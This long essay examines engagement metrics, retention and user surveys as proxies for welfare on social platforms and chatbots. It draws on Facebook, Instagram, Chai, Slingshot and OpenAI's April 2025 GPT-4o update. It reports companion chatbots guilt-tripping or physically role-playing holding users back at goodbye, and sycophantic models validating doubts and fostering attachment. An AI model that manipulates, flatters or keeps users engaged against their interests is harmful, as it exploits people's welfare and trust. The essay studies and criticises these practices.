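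Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The researchers had made a weaker claim, that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed that claim more directly, saying that people will find ways to exploit anything a company optimizes and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage.

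When that team proposed extending its fix beyond civic and health posts, Zuckerberg was reluctant. Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal in April 2020, told colleagues afterwards: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI as a means to wellbeing, and two years later a proposed safeguard had to avoid lowering it. (Facebook did cut the "angry" reaction to zero points later in 2020. In 2021 it said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.)

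The holdout survey could easily have missed this kind of harm. Publishers and parties wrote their posts for everyone on Facebook, so users in the holdout could see the angrier posts too. Any harm common to both groups would cancel out when Facebook compared them.

### A kinder name for engagement

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric was still an engagement metric, because it counted things users do with posts, such as commenting. Axios (2018) described the change at the time as a move from "time spent" to "engagement". The experiments used to set MSI's weights also measured activity, estimating how much more people would post.

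The target still reflected something users valued. They found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the new ranking favoured close friends. But when engagement and users' interests conflict, the company's choice between them matters.

In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. Staff suggested relying less on MSI and recommending more video, although the change to MSI was meant to reduce passive video. By the end of September, 11 countries had a similar mix of MSI and video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase the number of sessions, which would be a reason to reject a wellbeing measure only if the real goal was more sessions.

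### Instagram hides the likes

In "Project Daisy", Instagram tested hiding like counts on other people's posts because teenagers had told the company that the counts made them anxious. Users could still see the counts on their own posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that negative social comparison fell by 2%, with no effect on general wellbeing.

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard working paper, reproduces many of the detailed results. The table shows average survey answers from younger users after seven weeks, with about 2,700 people in each group.

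| Question about the past week | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about your number of likes? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

According to the paper's summary, the test had positive effects on teenagers' wellbeing, but these figures don't support that. Younger users did become more likely to say that hiding likes would make Instagram better for them, which is an opinion about the feature, not a measure of their wellbeing. Staff were more cautious in a slide for Zuckerberg, quoted in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021): "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures."

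Hiding likes also reduced Instagram's revenue by about 1%, likes by 1.2% and comments by 2.1% across all users in the test. The research team said that whether to launch it was a judgment call. Executives argued that the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. In May 2021, Instagram made it an optional setting.

Making hidden like counts optional removed most of whatever benefit they had. According to an internal document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A company can therefore truthfully say that everyone has access to a wellbeing feature that fewer than 1% of users turn on.

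### Why the narrow goals moved

When Instagram hid like counts, people compared their likes noticeably less, felt slightly less negative comparison and reported no change in general wellbeing. These measures aren't on a common scale, but the effect was weaker for outcomes less directly related to like counts. Hiding the counts makes them harder to compare, but general wellbeing also depends on school, sleep, family and everything else people saw that week.

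Hiding likes may also have helped only a small group of users. If it raised wellbeing by 0.2 SD for one teenager in 20 and did nothing for the others, the average would have risen by 0.01 SD. Instagram's survey of younger users had a margin of error of about 0.05 SD, so it would almost certainly have missed an increase that small. Its null result is much weaker evidence than Facebook's survey of 100,000 people, although even that survey could have missed a benefit to so few users.

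One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers, for instance, but raising general wellbeing is very hard, and even large ranking changes usually shift it by less than 0.05 SD. Sparing a 14-year-old unwanted messages from strangers is worthwhile even if their life satisfaction stays the same, so a team might sensibly choose the narrow goal, but it shouldn't then claim to have improved teenagers' wellbeing.

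### What a long conversation means

Chatbot companies could easily repeat YouTube's first mistake by counting messages the way YouTube counted clicks. A viewer who had to click through several videos to find the right one added to YouTube's count. Similarly, a user who rewords a question five times because the answers keep missing the point sends five messages, so counting messages would reward the chatbot for bad answers.

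Minutes are hardly better, because people have long conversations for very different reasons:

| Why it ran long | What the conversation might look like | What else the company would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Each message adds something to the same program or document | Whether the finished work was any good |
| Confusion | The user rewords the question or corrects the chatbot | Whether the user ever got an answer |
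| Enjoyment | Stories, games, idle curiosity | Whether the user was glad of it the next day |
| Attachment | The user treats the chatbot as a companion and finds it hard to leave | Whether they are seeing less of other people |

One conversation can belong in several rows. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours after a breakup may feel comforted and also become more attached to it. A company can't solve this problem by aiming for shorter conversations, because that would penalize patient help with a tax return as well as the conversations it wants to discourage. The problem is bigger for chatbots than for feeds, since people seldom scroll for longer because they are working on something difficult.

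Time spent is also a less meaningful measure when the chatbot works on its own. OpenAI pointed out in August 2025 that its ChatGPT agent could book a doctor's appointment without the user being in the app. OpenAI accepts that less time can be a sign of success, but it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects people to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them.

OpenAI added that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe the measure or give any results. Anthropic's rule against fostering excessive engagement is an instruction about Claude's behaviour, not a measure of success. In 2018 Facebook was just as open as OpenAI about accepting that people would spend less time on its site. Outsiders could judge that promise only later, when leaked documents revealed the weights, the holdout results and what Facebook did when its goals conflicted.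 OpenAI's statement gives no such details about ChatGPT.

### Break reminders

OpenAI announced one concrete change that day. During long sessions, ChatGPT would show the message "is this a good time for a break?", with one button to keep chatting and another marked "This was helpful". The company presented this as a way to keep users in control of their time.

A platform can suggest breaks without sacrificing engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, designed a system that schedules breaks to maximize long-term engagement. In their model, good recommendations bring people back more often, but heavy use reduces their interest, and a break lets it recover.

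Their equations give the rate at which a user settles into visiting as

visits = *k* × (1 − *a*/*s*) / *s*

where *s* is the share of visits on which the system recommends something instead of suggesting a break, *a* compares the user's natural tendency to drift away with the pull of the recommendations, and *k* reflects how quickly interest recovers and wears out. Take a user for whom *a* is 0.25. With no breaks, *s* is 1 and the rate is 0.75*k*. If the system suggests a break on half of all visits, the rate rises to *k*. The user now sees a third fewer recommendations but visits a third more often.

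Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated behaviour built from real ratings data, so they haven't shown that breaks have this effect on actual users, let alone on people talking to a chatbot. But their model shows why a company can't treat return visits as proof that its reminders are good for people, because the same reminder could free up someone's evening or only keep them from tiring of the product.

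OpenAI could find out which by randomly withholding the reminder from some people who have long sessions, then asking everyone a few weeks later how often they had chatted for longer than they wanted to. A survey might detect an effect because the question is narrow and close to what the reminder is supposed to change.

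## Return visits as a measure of welfare

A company that has stopped measuring time spent can still measure how many users return, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform". This makes it a more credible measure of welfare than clicks or viewing time, because returning users already know what they got from the app last time and could do something else instead.

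### Why companies trust it

People who are free to leave should stop using a product that serves them badly. Misleading thumbnails can win clicks, but viewers who keep falling for them will eventually stop visiting. This may be why YouTube's retention rose after it stopped maximizing clicks.

Later research on feeds gives this argument some support. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examines people who had been active on a platform at most one day a week. About 4% of them then became active at least three days a week for two consecutive weeks. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content both predicted this change. Several shallower signals seemed to predict it too, but they were associated with a lower chance of it once the researchers controlled for how many items each person had seen. Participants in Cunningham and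 colleagues' workshop similarly had the impression that long comments and bookmarks tend to matter more for retention than quick reactions do.

Retention data also cover every user, including those who don't answer surveys. People who have given up on a product are especially hard to survey, but the company's logs record their absence automatically. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) treats a user's return as an overall estimate of how satisfied they were at the end of the previous session. OpenAI's spokeswoman Hannah Wong made a similar argument to the New York Times, saying that returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

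The fullest recent defence of return visits as a measure of welfare concerns a mental-health chatbot, where one might expect the target to be users' symptoms. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Slingshot AI tuned its chatbot, Ash, over eight rounds. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed changes to Ash's written instructions. The company tried the new versions on users for about 48 hours and rejected any that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy. Of the rest, it kept the one that brought the most people back the next day, provided it beat the current version.

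The winners' measured gains add up to a 29.4% rise in next-day retention. That figure is too high because each winner's measured gain was partly due to luck. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this and estimated a rise of 13.2%. Only two of the eight rounds produced a clear result on their own.

They did not use the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, because it burdens users and the people who stop filling it in may differ from those who continue. They also note that Ash users who engage more show more improvement on the questionnaire, and that a company cannot measure long-run benefits until enough users stay that long.

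The first and last of these reasons are sound, but the link between engagement and improvement is weaker than it looks. People whose mood is improving may find it easier to keep using an app, and someone who has recovered has less need to open it. Even if using Ash helps on average, the changes that bring people back the next day may not help. To find out whether they do, Slingshot would have to compare symptoms between users of the old and new versions.

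### Chai's experiments

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its 2023 paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, is an early example of a company saying openly that it built a chatbot to bring people back. The paper assumes that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return more often.

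Chai trained a small reward model to predict, from past conversations, whether a reply would keep the user talking. Some versions also predicted whether the user would ask for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies at a time, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

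Some of this gain probably came from better conversation. The underlying chatbot, GPT-J, was weak by today's standards, and Chai found that avoiding replies likely to get one or two stars lengthened conversations more than favoring replies likely to get four, the maximum. But the company measured only conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention, none of which covers a user's life outside the app.

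The tests also show why companies that want retention often use a faster measure instead. Measuring thirty-day retention takes thirty days, and the chatbot has to stay the same throughout. Chai first compared conversation lengths, usually over twelve hours, and ran the retention test only on versions that beat the previous best. A version that shortened conversations but gave people more reason to return would not have reached the retention test.

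Developers still work this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot whose developers run an A/B test on every model update. They judge success mainly by how regularly people use the chatbot and how much its active users do with it.

### Habit and weak self-control

The argument for retention assumes that each visit is a fresh decision. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital addiction*, 2026) ran an experiment to measure how far this is true of social media. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

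To test for habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference of about 8%. The lasting reduction suggests that visits partly reflect habit rather than a fresh decision each time.

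To test for self-control problems, the experiment let another randomly chosen group set optional daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. 89% of the group used the limits, and average use of the apps fell by 16% over twelve weeks. Participants would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they fully trusted themselves to stop.

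Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

People can overuse social media and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of unwanted use at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. High retention is therefore some evidence that a product is worth having.

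A rise in retention after an update is much weaker evidence of welfare. Even if people would choose roughly two-thirds of their use in advance, they might not choose the same share of any increase. A new notification, for example, might add only visits that people would rather not make. Habit can then sustain those visits after the novelty wears off, so even a gain in retention that lasts for months may not benefit users.

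The experiment is an imperfect guide to chatbots. It measured minutes of use, which someone can cut in half while still opening an app every day. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers had walked them through setting their limits. The study also predates the boom in short videos. Habit can also be harmless, as Allcott and colleagues point out, because people get more out of some products as they learn to use them. A programmer who opens a chatbot every morning without thinking about it may have found a good tool.

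### Wanting it more and liking it less

With companion chatbots, people may also return because they have become attached. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

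People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. But people who used the warmer versions felt sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and that gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. They did not find the warmer versions more helpful, and after four weeks their emotional and social health was no better.

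Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, but some of them would show this pattern by chance because both trends are noisy. The random assignment provides better evidence. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warmer version instead of a colder one. Among those who also talked about emotional topics instead of politics, it was about one extra person for every 11.

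Participants followed a schedule, so Kirk and colleagues could not see who would have returned unprompted. Still, the results suggest that a longer test may not detect that users enjoy a chatbot less over time, because they may keep returning anyway.

### "Before you go"

Some companion apps put pressure on people at the moment they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the part of a user on six apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, some ignored the goodbye, and some role-played physically holding the user back. The rate ran from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. (The audit cannot show whether anyone at these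 companies asked for such replies or the models picked them up in training.)

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages when the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, and 3.60 when it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing". Every tactic kept people longer than the ordinary farewell, but none did so because people were enjoying themselves. The "before you go" line worked by making people curious, while anger explained some of the extra messages from other tactics. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

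Retention should be harder to inflate than message counts here, since people can resent a clingy chatbot and delete it. A final experiment suggests that this protects the measure only in some cases. People read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot's farewell | Intention to quit |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 43 |
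| "You're leaving already?" | 48 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 60 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 74 |

The differences between the neutral farewell and the next two rows could easily be due to chance. A company that tracked how many users quit would probably drop the arm-grabbing but might well keep the curiosity hook, which had also been the most effective at keeping people in the conversation. These results are stated intentions about an imaginary app, so they are only a rough guide to who would really quit.

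### When leaving is costly

People may also stay because leaving would mean losing something they can't get elsewhere. A viewer can switch video sites fairly easily, but someone who has talked to the same chatbot for a year may feel that they couldn't find the same companion in another product.

Users' reactions to two updates show how much some of them had come to depend on a particular persona. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. Between the 30 days before each update and the 30 days after, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had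 turned into someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

Reddit users are often unusually heavy users, and the wording of a post is not enough to diagnose its writer. But the reaction does not seem limited to these two updates. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions, after which expressions of anxiety, stress and grief on Reddit rose immediately.

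De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. Grief may even be a sign that the companion was doing them good. But attached users are no longer free to leave in the sense required by the argument for retention as a measure of welfare. A separate study, described in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, found that few of the users mourning GPT-4o considered a competitor. One explained, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." If a company makes such a product somewhat worse or more expensive, many of its most attached users may stay.

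Memory could keep people using a chatbot in a more ordinary way, because they would have to tell a new one about their job, family and preferences. There is little evidence for this. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Participants noticed the memory, but it had little effect on how much they liked the chatbot or how they felt afterwards. They had no rival chatbot to switch to, so the trial didn't test whether memory discourages switching.

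Other people can also make an app hard to leave. Allcott and colleagues note that one person's overuse may draw in peers, though their experiment did not measure this. Suppose an app leaves every student in a class $10 a month worse off than if nobody had it, but a student who quits alone loses another $20 by missing the plans friends make there. Every student stays, so retention is perfect even though the app makes them all worse off. Chatbots are less exposed to this problem because they work just as well for someone whose friends don't use them. It could still arise where people compete, as when a student keeps using a chatbot for essays only because their classmates do.

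### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can assume that such cases are rare and that, for most users, approval and return visits reflect their welfare. OpenAI relied on signals like these in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It has published two accounts of what happened.

According to OpenAI's fuller account, dated 2 May, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent information, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory may also have contributed in some cases.

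OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before real users see a model, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI says that none of this hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy, and its release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the offline and A/B results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

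The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model praised users excessively, but OpenAI was more worried that it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its May account, it promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to add tests for sycophancy.

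OpenAI did not say in either statement that return visits influenced the decision, although the second lists "usage patterns" among the things it checks in A/B tests. The claim that they did comes from the New York Times, whose reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested them on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

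The Times also reports more specific internal doubts than OpenAI does. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to flatter the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged the problem, unless the company meant only the formal testing.

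The Times reports that OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, even though Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of whom had been returning daily for hours at a time. These cases can't establish how often such crises happened or how much the chatbot contributed, but returning daily plainly didn't mean that these people were doing well.

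On either account, OpenAI did not train the model to bring people back. It used thumbs ratings in training, and, if the Times is right, return visits helped HH win the comparison afterwards. Flattery can raise both measures, so return visits were not the independent check on the ratings that they should have been. Users may also have returned because HH had better memory or fresher information, and OpenAI could not have distinguished these reasons from flattery using a single retention figure.

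Return visits remained a goal. According to four employees, ChatGPT head Nick Turley told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Telling useful returns from compulsive ones

People return to a chatbot from need, pleasure, habit or attachment, and these visits look identical in a log. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) makes the same point about feeds and adds that some users return only because they lack an alternative. To tell the reasons apart, a company needs at least one more piece of information about each visit.

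The easiest way to find out whether people intended to visit is to ask them. During an A/B test, the company could ask a random sample of people, as they open the chatbot, whether they had meant to use it today. It could then count only the intended visits. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might change a decision.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who came back the following week | 50% | 53% |
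| Share of those who had meant to | 90% | 84% |
| Users who came back and had meant to | 45% | 44.5% |
| Users who came back without meaning to | 5% | 8.5% |

The new version has higher retention, but the whole gain comes from visits that people hadn't intended. The company could add a second pair of questions, following Kirk and colleagues, and regularly ask people how much they enjoy the conversations and how sad they are when one ends. If sadness keeps rising while enjoyment falls, the company should not take continued use as approval. Questions about enjoyment would also have revealed the problem with the "before you go" line, which kept people in the chat without making the prospect of continuing more enjoyable.

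But people don't always know why they came back. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their own self-control problems. Some will say they meant to open an app when they did it without thinking. Besides asking users, a company therefore needs to see what they do when staying away becomes easier.

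A chatbot company could pay a random group of regular users to stay away for three weeks, then stop paying, track their visits for several more weeks, and ask how they managed without the chatbot. If most return at once and say they struggled to do particular tasks without it, that would be good evidence that it is useful. If many return less than before and don't miss it, their earlier visits were probably habit. The questions are needed because people return quickly both to useful tools and to things they crave. Participants should volunteer and know what they are agreeing to, because someone attached to a companion chatbot could find three weeks without it distressing.

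As a gentler option, the company could let a random group of users cap their own daily use from the next day onwards, and compare their use with everyone else's. Whatever they cut is use they would rather avoid. The result depends heavily on how the company offers the limits. Allcott and colleagues guided people through the settings and 89% used them, while fewer than 1% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to find the switch themselves. If almost nobody turns on a limit buried in a menu, the company learns very little about whether people are happy with how often they return.

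## Surveying users about replies, sessions and their lives

Usage logs don't record whether people meant to open an app or were glad they did, so platforms also run surveys. An item-level survey covers one post, video or reply. A session survey covers one visit, and a user-level survey covers a person's overall experience, attitudes or life. Broader questions come closer to measuring long-run welfare, but product changes affect the answers less.

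| Level | Example from a feed | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | "Was this video worth your time?" | Differences between videos, within days | Effects that build up over many videos |
| Session | Which problems did you have on your homepage today? | Too much clickbait, too little variety | Effects that appear after the visit |
| User | How satisfied are you with your life? | Large changes over months | Small changes, or changes for a few people |

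### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

Platforms run item-level surveys on a small random sample of users and items. Random sampling avoids the skew in likes and comments, which come disproportionately from a few very active people. A survey can also clear up what a like means. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, someone who likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys may like the awards, the singer or the dress.

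By 2016 Facebook was asking over a thousand people a day to rate their experience, according to Zhang and Chen's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016). Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used such surveys. But even a large survey covers a tiny fraction of what people see, so platforms use the answers to predict how people would rate the rest.

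Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the process for short videos:

1. Every day, Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. It reweights the answers to correct for the kinds of people who seldom respond.
3. It trains a small model to predict whether a particular user would give a particular video a good rating. Much of the input comes from predictions the ranking system already makes, such as the chance of a like.
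4. It adds the result to the ranking score, so videos with high predicted interest move up and those with low predicted interest move down.

Meta's previous method guessed people's interests from their behaviour. When it judged that a video matched someone's interests, the person agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. Meta had tuned the ranking to the same survey question, so the ratings show that people got more videos they found relevant, but they don't measure whether watching those videos was good for people.

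These predictions are usually weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they account for roughly 4% of the variation. If the platform showed only the top tenth of posts by prediction, real answers would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the average for all posts. That gain is worthwhile over hundreds of posts, but a single prediction is a very poor guide to whether one person was glad to see one post. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that works for cat videos may fail for politics.

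Even so, a weak prediction can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook also used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, although the question doesn't mention accuracy.

### How the wording changes the answers

Small changes in wording can change the answers considerably. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. People may be more willing to attribute a reaction to others than to admit it themselves.

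Another problem with five-point scales is that most people choose 4 or 5. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and if nearly every post meets it, the survey can't separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once addressed this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", a scale that distinguishes four levels of approval but only one of dissatisfaction.

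*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions that Meta asked users in 18 countries after a video, based on how much each answer helped a model predict whether the person would come back the next day.

| Question | Answers | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| None (past activity only) | – | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
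| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |

Only the first question made a statistically significant difference. It is the best choice for a company that wants more return visits, but it is a poor measure of welfare, because someone who hates how often they open the app can truthfully answer "very likely". "Worth your time" added nothing to the forecast of return visits, but it may still reflect value that return visits don't. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that their results cover only a short period and don't establish long-run value to users.

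A company can also choose a survey question because it produces the answers the company wants. Several platforms tried different wordings until the answers matched quality scores they already had. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. A team can guard against this by fixing its wording before it sees which version of the product users rate higher.

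### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether engagement ranking shows people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the top ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

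People rated the engagement-ranked posts slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but the political ones lower (0.18 SD). The ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking. A company that relied on time spent would have misjudged what its users wanted, at least for politics.

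Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without adding posts from the reader's own side.

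The third feed is only a rough test, because the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of the posts in its small pool. Still, it suggests that ranking by stated preferences can reduce some of the harm from ranking by clicks while continuing to show people one-sided political posts, because those are part of what they ask for.

### Asking about people's lives

A company could avoid these problems by asking people how their lives are going, but changes to a feed rarely move the answers enough to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures, such as wellbeing and political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. On a ten-point life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a tenth of a point. Only a very large survey can detect a difference that small, and Facebook's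 survey of 100,000 people in 2018 found no difference.

An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people, so a team that expects a particular group to benefit or suffer should survey enough people from that group to measure the effect on them.

Questions about specific experiences are more sensitive to changes in a product than general questions about wellbeing. Meta has regularly asked users whether they encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. Instagram used such questions in a 2020 experiment and found that recent changes had made bullying less severe, though no less common. A general question would probably have missed this.

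*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests the same is true of chatbots. In a three-week trial, 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Researchers repeatedly asked how inclined they were to seek advice from AI and from people close to them. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between these two ratings by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 SD. The shift appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. Participants shifted towards AI largely because they felt it understood them.

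One platform at the workshop recommended session surveys because they cover more than a single post but respond to product changes more readily than life satisfaction does. In YouTube's version, people could tick complaints such as too many clickbait videos or too few new topics, so the company also learned what to fix.

### Three surveys for a chatbot

Chatbots' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons resemble an item-level survey, but users decide when to press them, so the ratings have the same bias as likes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to examine over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

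The ratings suggest that a thumbs rating can reflect a harm only if the user has already recognized it. Some users sent relationship messages that Claude had written for them, then told it things like "it wasn't me". The thumbs-up share in these conversations was well below average. But it was above average when users had come to hold a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The evidence is limited, because the classifier makes mistakes and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Severe cases are also rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

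A company could remove the self-selection by asking a random sample of users about a random reply. To measure anything longer than a reply, it needs to ask a question at the end of the session. But chatbot sessions have no clear end, since a user may close the window and resume the conversation an hour later. Platforms solve a similar problem by asking about the last visit at the start of the next one.

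Survey questions should be about things users know. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people rated statements such as "The AI chatbot's main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself." To rate that statement, they had to guess how the chatbot works. They can better judge whether they got what they came for.

Feeling better at the end of a session is weak evidence of lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues measured people's mood immediately before and after each conversation in their month-long trial. On a 100-point scale, the warmer, relationship-seeking chatbots improved mood by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones. This advantage shrank over repeated conversations, and people were no healthier after the month. A company that asked only about mood after each session would have preferred the warmer versions.

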